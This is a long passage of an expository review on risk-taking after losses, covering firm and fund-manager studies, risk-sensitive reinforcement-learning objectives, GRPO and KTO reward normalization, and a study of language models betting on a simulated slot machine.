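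Lack of cash could also stop a small firm from investing. Audia and Greve adjusted for cash flow from operations and still found the difference, but lenders may have been less willing to finance small firms in trouble. Expansion increased debts and interest burdens significantly in small firms but not in large ones. Managers of small firms may have correctly judged that expansion was more dangerous for their firms, without any shift of attention.

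Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2016), in *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival*, followed 14,760 new Swedish professional-services ventures for up to eight years. Most had started with fewer than two employees. When a venture's survival was under threat, entrepreneurs were more likely to try to grow it than to close it, especially if it was older. Those with larger ventures were less likely to close them, but also less inclined to grow them. Size therefore seems to have made threatened ventures more cautious, whereas it made shipbuilders bolder.

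Hiring another consultant risks far less than enlarging a shipyard, which may partly explain the difference. A tiny venture that earns too little to support its founder may also have no cautious way to survive. Growth would then resemble the risk-neutral agent's gamble near ruin, although it isn't necessarily a bad bet.

Audia and Greve cite Greve's finding that low-performing shipbuilders spent more on research and development but did not launch more innovations. Managers had apparently searched harder for solutions without becoming more willing to take risks on them. In another study of the industry, Greve (2003) found that high performance slowed the growth of production assets, while slack (spare resources) had no effect.

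Meta-analyses have now pooled much of this literature. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021) covers 113 studies and examines why responses vary. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, by Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, collects 259 effect sizes from 154 studies, most of which started from the prediction that firms respond more when performance is below aspiration. Both combine many kinds of organizational response, so cutting costs and staking reserves on a new product may both count as responding. An average across these responses can show whether poor results prompt action, but may not show whether firms take more risk.

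Inconsistent definitions of aspiration and risk-taking are another problem. Hahn and Lehman (2022), in *Towards a Multi-Dimensional Perspective of Performance Feedback and Risk Taking*, found that some studies compare aspirations with current performance and others with accumulated wealth. Some measure how readily managers take a risk and others how much they put at stake. In simulations, these choices led to inconsistent results for firms' long-term performance and survival. For example, a firm with large reserves and a bad year is behind its aspiration if the measure is current performance, but may be ahead if it is accumulated wealth.

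### Fund managers who trail at mid-year

Mutual fund managers compete in something like an annual contest. Investors move money into funds with excellent results, and managers usually earn more as their funds grow. A manager who is behind in June might therefore take more risk, hoping to finish near the top.

In *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks compared how much the monthly returns of 334 growth-oriented funds varied before and after the middle of each year from 1976 to 1991. Volatility rose more in funds that had been losing than in funds that had been winning.

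When Jeffrey Busse re-examined the question with daily returns in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001), the effect disappeared. Monthly returns give only six observations for each half-year, and correlations between returns on successive days can bias the volatility calculated from monthly data. Ranking funds by their results can also mislead, because in a rising market the leaders in June will include many funds that took unusually high risk in the first half. If those funds then return to their normal risk, the losers will seem to have increased theirs by comparison, even if they changed nothing.

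Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele found in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking* (2009) that managers who were behind at mid-year reduced risk relative to the leaders when they had more reason to fear losing their jobs, and increased it when that danger was low and the prospect of higher pay mattered more. This fits a shift between survival and aspiration, with the manager's job as the survival point, but it also fits a manager who has no reference point and responds only to changing incentives.

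Contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, who bet part of their score on a final question, also have to watch their rivals. Boyle and Shapira (2012) studied the show's Tournament of Champions in *The Liability of Leading* and found that leaders focused on their aspiration point, while followers shifted their attention between aspiration and survival. In *The Perils of Betting to Win*, they reported that very few of these expert players made the strategically best bet, so a purely rational account of the contest would miss much of what contestants do.

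### What a second reference point adds

If managers consider only their aspiration level, two firms that are equally far below it should take similar risks. If managers also consider a survival point, the firm with smaller reserves may cut back while the other expands. A new line of credit could also make managers bolder without changing their aspiration, because it moves the firm further from failure.

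A single reference point can also produce caution near ruin if the value function turns concave there, as Kahneman and Tversky allowed. The managers who became cautious when losses turned ruinous therefore do not prove that attention shifted from the aspiration to survival. More distinctively, the attention explanation predicts that drawing managers' attention to survival will change their choices even if the firm's resources and the available gambles stay the same. Experimenters can test this directly, but company accounts record only what managers did and not what they were paying attention to.

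A focus of attention, like a freely chosen reference point, explains little if a researcher infers it from the choice itself. Audia and Greve avoided this by predicting beforehand that attention would depend on firm size, but they did not observe what managers were thinking about. Board minutes written before an investment would be better evidence, especially if they showed whether directors discussed a missed profit target or how many months of cash remained.

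As in the study of distressed banks, failed gambles can vanish from the data. Suppose 100 firms each have 10 units left and take an even bet to win or lose 45, hoping to get closer to their aspiration level of 100. About half are ruined, and the others rise to 55. If a researcher includes only firms that file accounts at the end of the year, the ruined firms drop out, and the only firms that look distressed will be any cautious ones still near 10. Just one of the 11 shipbuilders failed during the study, so their records contain little evidence about the last decisions before ruin.

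## Learning agents whose policy depends on the return so far

Managers compare this year's profit with last year's, so a past loss can change how much risk they take. A learning agent that maximizes its average return has no reason to consider past rewards when it chooses an action. Its total for an episode is the accumulated return (the sum of the rewards received so far) plus the rewards still to come, and it can only affect the rewards still to come. Two such agents in the same state, facing the same odds, should choose the same action even if one has lost 100 and the other has won 100.

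As with Chen's agent near ruin, past losses matter only if they change the state, for example by leaving a trading program with less money to bet.

### What makes past losses matter

History becomes relevant when designers reward an agent for a curved function of its total return. The agent then maximizes

E[u(A + G)]

where A is the accumulated return, G is the return still to come and u is the curve. If u is a straight line, A only adds a constant. If u bends, A determines which part of the curve the possible outcomes fall on, so the agent has to know A to choose well.

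Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, show how to find the best policy when u is continuous and increasing. They treat the accumulated total as part of the state and work backwards from the end of the episode, a method known as dynamic programming:

V_0(x, y) = u(y)

V_n(x, y) = max E[V_{n−1}(x′, y + r)]

Here x is the state, y is the return so far, and n is the number of steps left. The maximum is over the available actions, each of which brings a reward r and leads to a new state x′. The agent applies u only to the final total.

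Suppose an agent first wins or loses 100 on a coin flip. It can then stop or bet another 100, with a 48% chance of winning. If u is the 1992 value function measured from the starting point, the agent stops after a win and bets after a loss, a plan with a value of −33.2. If the agent can't see the result of the first flip, it must either always stop, which has a value of −36.0, or always bet, which has a value of −36.5, so it never bets. With the same objective, the agent gambles for resurrection only if it can tell that it is behind. Hiding this from a real agent may be difficult, because an account balance or a score on the screen also reveals it.

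Lepel and Barakat prove that the current state, the time and the accumulated reward are all an agent needs to know for any objective that depends only on the distribution of the final total. It does not need to remember how it accumulated that reward. Such an agent makes the same choice at 100 behind whether it has just fallen there or has climbed back from 300 behind. If its designers want it to count losses from its highest past total, they must also record that peak.

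*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls the recorded amount the agent's stock. The designer chooses its starting value, which can serve as a reference point. For example, if an agent earns 1 for each apple and aims to finish with a stock of exactly zero, it will collect three apples when it starts at −3.

Discounting later rewards complicates this. If each reward counts for γ times as much as one a step earlier, the stock changes according to

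c(t+1) = (c(t) + r(t+1)) / γ

where c(t) is the stock and r(t+1) is the next reward. Dividing by γ makes a shortfall grow like a debt with interest. With γ = 0.997, an agent that starts 100 behind and earns nothing will need rewards of 200 to catch up after 231 steps. Ávila Pires and colleagues saw some agents act at random until their shortfall had become too large to make up.

Exponential utility is an exception to the need for memory. If u(x) = −e^(−kx), with k above zero, then

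u(A + G) = e^(−kA) × u(G)

The first factor is positive and the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The same is true of the risk-seeking version, e^(kx). An agent with that utility may accept terrible bets, but just as readily when it is ahead as when it is behind. Howard and Matheson studied agents with constant risk sensitivity in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). According to Ávila Pires and colleagues, Marthe and colleagues later showed that linear and exponential utilities are the only ones that dynamic programming can optimize without the accumulated return, at least when episodes have a fixed length and rewards are not discounted. Lepel and Barakat add that even these utilities can require the accumulated return once an agent also distorts probabilities.

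An agent that uses its accumulated return will not necessarily chase losses, because whether it bets more or less after a loss depends on the shape of its utility function u. In a casino game that Bäuerle and Rieder analyse, the gambler's utility is a power of her capital, and the best fraction to bet is the same however much she has. If her utility is the square root of her capital and she wins 60% of the time, she should bet about 38% of what she has, so her stake drops from about 38 to 19 when her capital falls from 100 to 50.

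### Four objectives for an agent that is behind

Designers can make an agent sensitive to risk in several ways, and these have very different effects once it is behind. One common choice is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average result in the worst cases. Formally, the CVaR at level τ is

(1/τ) ∫ Q(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ

where Q(t) is the return that the agent falls short of in a share t of cases. At τ = 5%, the agent judges a plan by its average return in the worst 5% of cases.

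The table shows the lowest chance of winning at which an agent will make one last bet to win or lose 100. The reference point, the target and the CVaR cut-off (explained below) are all zero, and the agent uses true probabilities.

| What the agent maximizes | Level | 100 behind | 300 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| S-shaped utility of the total | 69% | 46% | 49% |
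| Chance of ending at zero or better | 100% | Any chance | No preference |
| CVaR of the total | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Sum of the values of each reward | 69% | 69% | 69% |

The agent with S-shaped utility behaves as in the earlier examples, but the agent with a target takes much greater risks. When it is 100 behind, it plays boldly, like the roulette player, and accepts the bet however small the chance of winning. When it is 300 behind, even winning the last bet would not reach the target, so it is indifferent between gambling and playing safe.

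Ávila Pires and colleagues saw something similar in a small grid world. They trained an agent to maximize the average of its best outcomes, which they call optimistic CVaR. The riskiest path offered a one-in-eight chance of a return of about 4.5, but its average return was lower than the safe path's. When the agent sought the very best outcomes, it started down the risky path. If the first step gave no reward, the agent could no longer reach its target of at least 4, so it rated every action equally and moved at random. Even so, it ended with nothing only about 3% of the time, because its random moves often took it to cells with safe rewards.

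Ávila Pires and colleagues point out that seeking the best outcomes makes sense in some searches, such as looking for faster ways to multiply matrices, because a researcher can discard the failures. This reasoning does not apply to an agent that moves money, because its failures lose money.

A target without a deadline can create another problem. In one of Ávila Pires and colleagues' examples, the agent can collect a reward now or wait. Discounting shrinks the reward with each step, but any return above zero counts as success, so waiting one more step never seems to reduce the chance of success. Their algorithm can then produce a policy that waits forever and never collects the reward.

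An agent that maximizes CVaR never prefers a gamble to a sure amount that is better than the gamble's average, because the worst 5% of outcomes cannot average more than all outcomes together. Suppose the agent starts an episode with a choice between a sure loss of 100 and either of the two earlier gambles. The long shot has a 5% CVaR of −110, and the gamble with a 1% chance of losing 10,450 has a CVaR of −2,090, so the agent refuses both. This caution can worsen the agent's average result. For example, it would also refuse a gamble with a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, which has a CVaR of −200 but loses only 10 on average.

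A CVaR agent making a sequence of choices also needs to keep track of its return so far. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that it can plan in two steps. It finds a cut-off, the return that separates the worst 5% of outcomes from the rest, and minimizes its average shortfall below that cut-off. While it is level with the cut-off, it refuses any bet it might lose. Once it is well below, every further unit of shortfall counts equally, so it becomes risk neutral and accepts fair bets. It takes more risk after a loss, but still refuses bets that lose on average.

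The same agent may become careless when it is ahead. If it is 150 above the cut-off, it has no preference between stopping and taking a bet that will almost certainly lose 100, because that loss would not create a shortfall. Designers could avoid this by also giving some weight to the average return.

An agent that applies the value function to each reward separately starts afresh at every step, so it is just as reluctant to bet when it is 300 behind as when it is level. But it can still seek risk when every available action brings a loss, which makes the timing of rewards important. Suppose a program takes the place of the trader who is $1 million down on an open position. If it receives a reward each day for that day's change in value, it has already counted the loss and closes the position, as the trader does when she counts from where she stands now. If its designers postpone the reward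 until the position closes, they create the equivalent of a paper loss. Closing now would then bring a sure loss of $1 million, so the program doubles, even though it has no memory of past rewards.

Splitting rewards also changes their total value. With the 1992 estimates, a single loss of 100 has a value of −129.5, but a hundred losses of 1 total −225. An agent that adds up these values would accept a somewhat larger total loss if it came all at once, so its choices depend partly on how its designers divided time into steps.

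### Prospect theory in reinforcement learning

In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) say they are the first to combine reinforcement learning with cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of prospect theory. They apply the value function and probability weights to the whole return instead of to each reward. This objective cannot be written as a sum over steps, so the usual Bellman equation does not hold. Their algorithm picks a random change to all the policy's parameters, tries the policy with that change and with its opposite, and moves the parameters towards whichever scores better.

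The algorithm was tested on simulated traffic lights. The reference point for each route was the delay drivers would experience with lights on a fixed timetable, so a shorter delay counted as a gain and a longer one as a loss. Of the three controllers compared, one minimized the average delay, another also used the value function, and the third used both the value function and probability weights. The third controller achieved the highest prospect-theory score in 100 test simulations.

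This result shows that the algorithm can improve the score it was designed to maximize. It provides little evidence about gambling after losses, because the gains and losses belonged to different drivers and Prashanth and colleagues did not report whether the controller took more risk after delays had built up.

Lepel and Barakat's method changes the policy more directly. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm runs some episodes, then makes the actions in each episode more likely in proportion to its return. Their version compares the total return with the reference point and replaces the return with a number that depends on the value function and the probability weights. If the agent uses true probabilities, that number is the value of the return as a gain or loss.

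Probability weighting can make random choice the agent's best policy. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a gamble has an even chance of giving 1.5 or nothing. The agent treats a 10% chance as if it were 50%. It values always playing safe at 1, always gambling at about 1.08, and gambling one time in five at 1.19. The last is highest because it gives a 10% chance of 1.5, which the agent greatly overweights. An agent that overweights small chances of a large reward can therefore create such a chance by randomizing, even if its environment does not offer one.

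Lepel and Barakat also tested whether their prospect-theory agent would gamble over losses. It could accept a certain loss of 2 or take an even chance of losing 5 or nothing, which loses 2.5 on average. The prospect-theory agent learned to gamble, while an ordinary agent and one with a risk-averse exponential utility both learned to accept the certain loss. With the same settings, the prospect-theory agent avoided risk when the amounts were gains.

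This is a clear case of an artificial agent taking a bad bet to escape a loss, but its designers chose a value function with an exponent of 0.6, which makes it much more curved than one with the 1992 estimate of 0.88. With the 1992 value function and weights, the certain loss has a slightly higher value than the gamble, so the agent should choose the certain loss. The test also had only one step, so the agent had no earlier losses.

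In Lepel and Barakat's main experiments with longer episodes, the policies saw the current state and at most one previous state, so they could respond to their accumulated return only as far as those states revealed it. Lepel and Barakat also varied the reference point in a simulation of Bitcoin trading and found that lower reference points led to higher prospect-theory scores. We would expect this even if the trading stayed the same, because any given return is a larger gain when measured from a lower point. These experiments do not show whether agents learn to take more risk after falling behind. The game with two coin flips would test this directly, since chance alone would decide which agents were behind.

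### Policies that aim for a requested return

An agent without a curved utility function can also respond to past losses if its policy is designed to produce a particular return. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It is a sequence model, similar to those that predict the next word in a text. It learns from recorded episodes to predict each action from the recent states and actions and the return that followed. To use it, someone enters a desired return. The program subtracts each reward as it arrives, so the model's input always includes the return still needed, which goes up after a loss.

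Suppose the records contain a safe action that always earns 1 and a gamble that earns 10 with a 5% chance and otherwise loses 20. The gamble loses 18.5 on average. If a user asks for a total of 1, the model plays safe, because only the safe action has produced 1. But suppose it first loses 9 through bad luck. It then needs 10 to reach the target, and only the gamble has produced 10. It therefore gambles every time and ends at −27.5 on average, whereas playing safe would have left it at −8.

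The chance of winning does not affect this choice. Even if the gamble succeeded once in a million tries, a single success in the records would still be the only example of earning 10. The model has learned which action usually came before a return of 10, but the user wants to know which action is likely to produce one. The two actions are the same if each action always has the same result, but they can be very different when luck plays a part.

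Such a model may even choose worse gambles than an agent that cares only about reaching a target. Suppose the records also contain a skilful plan that earns 10 in 60% of attempts. People tried the plan 100 times and the gamble 9,900 times, so the records contain 60 successes from the plan and 495 from the gamble. A model that copies the proportions among these successes gambles 89% of the time when asked for 10. An agent that maximized its chance of reaching 10 would always choose the plan.

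If the user asks for a return of 10 at the start, the model gambles immediately, even though it is not behind. Asking for a return close to the best in the records is therefore risky if the best episodes were lucky.

Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba described this failure in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). They proposed grouping the recorded episodes so that an episode's group does not depend on luck, then training the model on each group's average return. In the example, every gamble would get the label −18.5 and every safe action the label 1, so the lucky gambles would no longer look like a way to earn 10. But a model that had lost 9 would still receive a request for 10, which would no longer match any label in its training data. Its designers would therefore also need to limit the returns it can be asked for.

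Ávila Pires and colleagues' agent also accepts a requested return, but it estimates the whole range of returns each action could bring and chooses the action that is best on average under its objective. The gamble's frequent losses therefore count against it. If the objective is to end as close as possible to the requested total, an agent that needs 10 plays safe, because it then misses by 9 instead of by 28.5 on average. If the objective is instead the chance of earning at least 10, the agent takes the gamble, which has a 5% chance of success, because playing safe has none.

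In a simple grid world, one trained agent came close to each of eight requested returns between −8 and 7. In a shortened version of the video game Pong, it came within about 0.3 points on average for requests between −4 and 2, but reached only 2.26 when Ávila Pires and colleagues asked for 4. They suspect that it had seen too few useful examples of high scores. The grid world contained no randomness in this test, so the results don't show how well the agent distinguishes luck from skill. Their tests of CVaR included random rewards, and the agent became more cautious when they told it to focus on its worst outcomes.

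## Baselines and group-relative rewards in policy-gradient training

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually score an answer by subtracting a baseline, the model's typical result, from the answer's reward. The difference is called the advantage, and it is negative when an answer earns less than the baseline, even if the reward was positive. Mathematically, this scoring doesn't produce models that gamble when they are behind, although it resembles counting losses from a reference point.

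### Why a baseline creates no loss domain

A policy gives each possible answer y a probability π(y), which depends on adjustable parameters. Training moves the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. That direction is the gradient, written ∇. Because ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y), the gradient is an average over the model's own answers:

∇E[R(y)] = Σ R(y)∇π(y) = E[R(y)∇log π(y)]

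This is the policy gradient. In practice, the training program samples some answers and makes each one more probable in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward changes the average update by −b × E[∇log π(y)], which is zero:

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) × ∇π(y)/π(y)

= ∇Σ π(y)

= ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the parameters cannot alter their sum. The baseline can be any number and can differ between prompts, as long as it does not depend on the answer being scored. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof for a baseline that changes with each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes.

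Suppose an agent is 100 behind and can either stay there or gamble, with a 49% chance of getting back to zero and a 51% chance of falling to 200 behind. Its policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of gambling, and currently picks each option half the time. Without a baseline, the average update is 0.5 toward staying put. Subtracting a baseline of −101, the agent's average result, leaves the average update unchanged but reduces the standard deviation of the updates from about 62 to 35. The agent learns to stay put, whereas the prospect-theory agent with the 1992 value function would gamble, since it accepts any chance of recovery above 45.7%.

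Scoring a reward as "worse than expected" therefore only reduces noise in training, and the trained agent has no loss domain. Reducing noise can still affect where a short training run ends up, but it does not favour gambling in particular.

### Scoring answers against each other

To set a baseline, the program needs an estimate of what the model usually achieves. Many methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which estimates the baseline from several answers to the same prompt instead. With G answers, answer i gets the score

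A_i = (R_i − m) / s

where R_i is its reward, m is the group's mean reward and s is the group's standard deviation. Suppose 2 of 8 answers to a maths problem are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. Each right answer then scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Strictly speaking, m depends on the answer being scored, since that answer is one of the eight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this does no harm, because subtracting the group mean gives (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other answers.

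Subtracting the mean also removes any loss that the answers have in common. Suppose a prompt describes a trading account that is already $1 million down, and the reward is the final balance. Every answer in the group starts from that loss, so it cancels out. The scores would be the same if the account were $1 million up and the later trades had the same results.

### What the division does to right-or-wrong rewards

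Subtracting the mean leaves the objective alone, but dividing by the standard deviation changes it. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that dividing the gradient of p by this number gives the gradient of

2 arcsin(√p)

With large groups, GRPO therefore maximizes the average of this function across prompts instead of the average success rate. It weights a small improvement on a prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Raising the success rate from 5% to 10% counts nearly twice as much as raising it from 50% to 55%.

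Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect on 215,608 maths problems, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B. In very large groups, the division raised the share of the training signal that comes from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Small groups weaken the effect because very easy and very hard problems often produce eight identical rewards, which give no signal.

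This reweighting is not a preference for risk, because the curve applies to the model's success rate on a prompt, and a higher success rate is better with or without the division. Davis and Recht point out that if there is only one question, maximizing any increasing function of the success rate is the same problem. The choice of function matters when raising the success rate on one prompt lowers it on another. The arcsine curve is also concave below 50% and convex above it, the reverse of prospect theory's value function.

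A right-or-wrong reward can encourage gambling by itself. If a wrong answer is penalized no more than admitting ignorance, a model does best by guessing. The trader doubled her position for a similar reason, since only ending the day at zero or better counted. This incentive comes from the reward, so removing the division would not remove it.

### How the division hides a rare catastrophe

With graded rewards, the division causes a more serious distortion. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The first group varies much more in quality, but both get the same scores after the division.

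The division also limits how bad a single answer can look. The scores in a group add up to zero, and their squares average 1. If one answer scores −z, the other scores add up to z, and their squares are smallest when they share it equally. The sum of all the squares is then

z² + z²/(G − 1) = G

which gives z = √(G − 1). In a group of eight, no answer can score below −2.65, however large its loss. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gives the slightly lower limit of (G − 1)/√G, which applies when the program uses the sample standard deviation.

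Suppose four of eight answers take a safe action that earns 1. The other four take a risky action, each independently having a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise earning 1.1. The risky action earns about −8.9 on average, so training should discourage it. The table shows the average score of the four risky answers.

| Catastrophes in the group | Chance | With the division | Without the division |
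|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.06% | +1.00 | +0.05 |
| One | 3.88% | −0.38 | −125 |
| Two or more | 0.06% | −0.58 | −250 |
| Average over all groups | | +0.95 | −4.96 |

The division makes training strongly reinforce the risky action. In the usual group, it turns an advantage of 0.05 into a score of 1. In the rare group with a catastrophe, it shrinks a loss of 1,000 to a score of −2.65, and the other three risky answers get positive scores. Making the catastrophe a thousand times worse would hardly change these scores. In evenly split groups like this one, training would reinforce the risky action as long as its chance of catastrophe was below about 25%.

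More experience does not correct this error, because the average of +0.95 already includes catastrophes at their true frequency. It would help an agent whose error came from never having seen the catastrophe.

The same calculation gives different scores to the two gambles available to the agent that is 100 behind, although both leave it 104.5 behind on average. If four of eight attempts stay put and four gamble, the long shot gets an average score of about −0.76 and the rare-catastrophe gamble about +0.95. Training therefore discourages the first and reinforces the second. But the scores would be the same if the agent were 100 ahead and faced the same changes in its position. Dividing by the standard deviation favours gambles that usually win a little and occasionally lose a lot, whether the agent is ahead or behind. It also shrinks rare large gains, so it can discourage a long shot worth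 taking.

### Training without the division

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a version that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation or by the length of the answer. A small Qwen model they trained this way on maths problems gave much shorter wrong answers than one trained with ordinary GRPO. That result mainly concerns the division by length. The experiment could not test how either method treats a rare catastrophe, because its rewards were only 0 or 1.

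In the worked example, removing the division is enough to make training discourage the risky action on average. But most groups still favour it slightly, and the correction comes from very large updates in about 4% of groups. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that extremely large advantages can make an update too aggressive. Capping them to keep training stable may therefore cause the updates to understate the size of the catastrophe again.

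Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning programs more often calculate the standard deviation across a whole batch of prompts. This raises the limit on a single score, but may not raise it enough. If every prompt in a batch posed the choice above and half the answers were risky, training would still slightly favour the risky action in a batch of 512 answers, but would discourage it in a batch of 1,024.

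The best experimental evidence of this kind of distortion comes from forecasting. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Forecasting 80% scores −0.50 on average and forecasting 99% scores −0.93, so the honest forecast is better. But the 99% forecast scores slightly higher when the event happens and much lower when it doesn't. In a group with four forecasts of each kind, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns every score into 1 or −1. The overconfident forecasts then average +0.6, so training reinforces them.

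Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this pattern in practice. They first trained a minimal model to predict random outcomes in 20 categories, allowing forecasts from 1% to 99%. With GRPO, it learned to predict 1% whenever the true chance was below half and 99% whenever it was above half. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. With the division, its forecasts were off by about 29 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 without the division. The forecasts in a group were all scored against the same outcome, whereas the risks in the table are independent, but the division shrinks the penalty for a large loss in both cases. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains language models to forecast events and leaves out the division for this reason.

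Wang found another failure that appears when a model is doing badly. He trained language models on household tasks in a text-based environment, with a reward of 10 for success and a bonus of at most 0.1 per episode for predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, differences in the bonus could account for most of the variation in reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnified them. The models eventually predicted almost perfectly and almost never completed a task. Making the bonus ten times smaller did not help, but removing the division did.

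These models behaved worse because they were failing, not because they had come to prefer risk. A group in which every attempt succeeded equally well would magnify the bonus in the same way. In Wang's experiments, the models settled for predictable situations, which is nearly the opposite of a desperate gamble.

### Penalties for unsafe behaviour

Designers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model does something unsafe. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), shows that combining the two before normalizing makes the penalty's real weight depend on how much each part varies within the group. Raising one penalty can also change the relative weights of the reward and the other penalties. The researchers instead normalize each part before combining them, and raise a penalty's weight whenever violations exceed a chosen rate.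 They report that this kept models closer to their limits in a grid world, a driving simulation and a maths task. *SafeDojo* (2026) takes a similar approach to training robots.

Separate normalization alone does not solve the problem of rare catastrophes. Suppose the designers in the earlier example count the catastrophe as a violation and only the 1 or 1.1 as reward. The risky answers then score +1 for reward every time, but their average score for violations is only about 0.015. The penalty needs about 67 times the weight of the reward before training discourages the risky action. An automatic adjustment can reach that weight only if the permitted rate of violations is low enough to trigger it. Girgis and colleagues also record only whether a violation occurred, so a designer has to set a separate, stricter limit for catastrophic ones.

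*RVPO* (2026) makes training more cautious by giving extra weight to an answer's worst score across several objectives, such as accuracy and safety. This discourages answers that do very well on one objective and badly on another. It does not account for how much results vary between attempts, so it offers little protection against an action that is usually good on every objective but occasionally disastrous.

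### Rewarding the best attempt or the highest rank

Some objectives do reward risk. One gives a model credit for the best of k attempts. With right-or-wrong rewards, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

This is also an increasing function of the success rate, and Davis and Recht's recipe for choosing the scores can reproduce it exactly if each group has at least k answers. Like the arcsine function, it mainly changes how much each prompt matters. At k = 8, a small improvement on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time counts about 90 times as much as the same improvement on a prompt it solves half the time.

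With graded rewards, the objective makes the agent prefer gambles. An agent that is 100 behind would refuse the long shot if it maximized its average result. But with eight independent attempts, it has about a 34% chance of at least one recovery, and its best attempt leaves it 73 behind on average, compared with 100 if it always stays put. The objective favours the long shot just as strongly when the agent is ahead, because adding the same amount to every attempt doesn't change any comparison. Like optimistic CVaR, it is useful only when someone can discard the failures.

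Rank-based rewards discard the size of each result. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that GRPO already does this in groups of two, because dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. In such a pair, the risky action from the table beats the safe one 99% of the time, and GRPO penalizes a loss of 1,000 no more than a loss of 1.

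Rewarding only the top answer in a group of eight encourages a different kind of gamble. If all eight are safe answers that tie, each has a one-in-eight chance of the reward. A risky answer has a higher expected reward if its chance of beating the others is more than 12.5%, even if it usually comes last.

None of this requires the model to be behind, since it normally writes each answer without seeing the others. But in a contest with several rounds and a visible scoreboard, a model that trails near the end can infer from the scores that safe play will probably lose. If second place earns no more reward than last, the model then has the same incentive to take risks as a fund manager who needs to finish near the top.

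### A value function inside the training loss

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), takes its value function from prospect theory. It trains a model on texts that people have labelled desirable or undesirable. The quantity it counts as a gain or loss is

r = log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to a text and π_ref(y) is the probability that a fixed earlier model gives to it. If r is positive, training has made the text more likely. *SLIME* (2026) writes out the loss function, which is equivalent to maximizing these values:

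λ_D × σ(β(r − z0)), for a desirable text

λ_U × σ(β(z0 − r)), for an undesirable text

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that is convex below zero and concave above it. The original method bases the reference point, z0, on the average of r over texts that the current model would generate. The number β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of text counts. A designer can imitate loss aversion by making λ_U larger than λ_D.

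The curve concentrates training on texts near the reference point. When β(r − z0) is 4 or −4, a small change in r has about a fourteenth of the effect it has at the reference point. A text that is already far more or far less likely than the reference point requires therefore has little further effect on training. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, the method did as well as or better than methods that need people to compare pairs of texts.

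The gains and losses in this S-shaped function are changes in the probability of a text, so the function does not give the trained model an S-shaped utility for money. A model that loses $1 million in a trading task does not enter the loss domain of its training objective, and the objective contains no accumulated return. A trained model might still double its position after a loss, but it would do so because of the texts it learned from.

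The labels can encourage risky choices even though the curve does not. Suppose people label records of past decisions by how each turned out. The rare-catastrophe gamble brings recovery 99% of the time, so 99% of its records are labeled desirable. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then makes the gamble more likely unless λ_U is at least 99 times λ_D, however large the loss in the remaining 1%. The long shot is labeled desirable only 5% of the time, so training with equal weights makes it less likely. If people instead judged each decision by the odds at the time, they could label both gambles undesirable, and the same training would discourage both.

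## Language-model agents in gambling and trading tasks

Language models learn from human writing, including stories of gamblers who chased their losses. A model might therefore imitate such gamblers even if its training objective does not reward doing so. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, looked for this behaviour by having six language models play a simulated slot machine. They use "addiction-like" to describe betting patterns and do not claim that the models feel cravings.

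### A slot machine that loses money

Each game began with $100. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so it lost 10% on average, and stopping immediately would have kept the most money on average. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose stakes between $5 and $100. Before each round the model received its balance, its earlier results and the length of any losing streak, and it could stop at any time.

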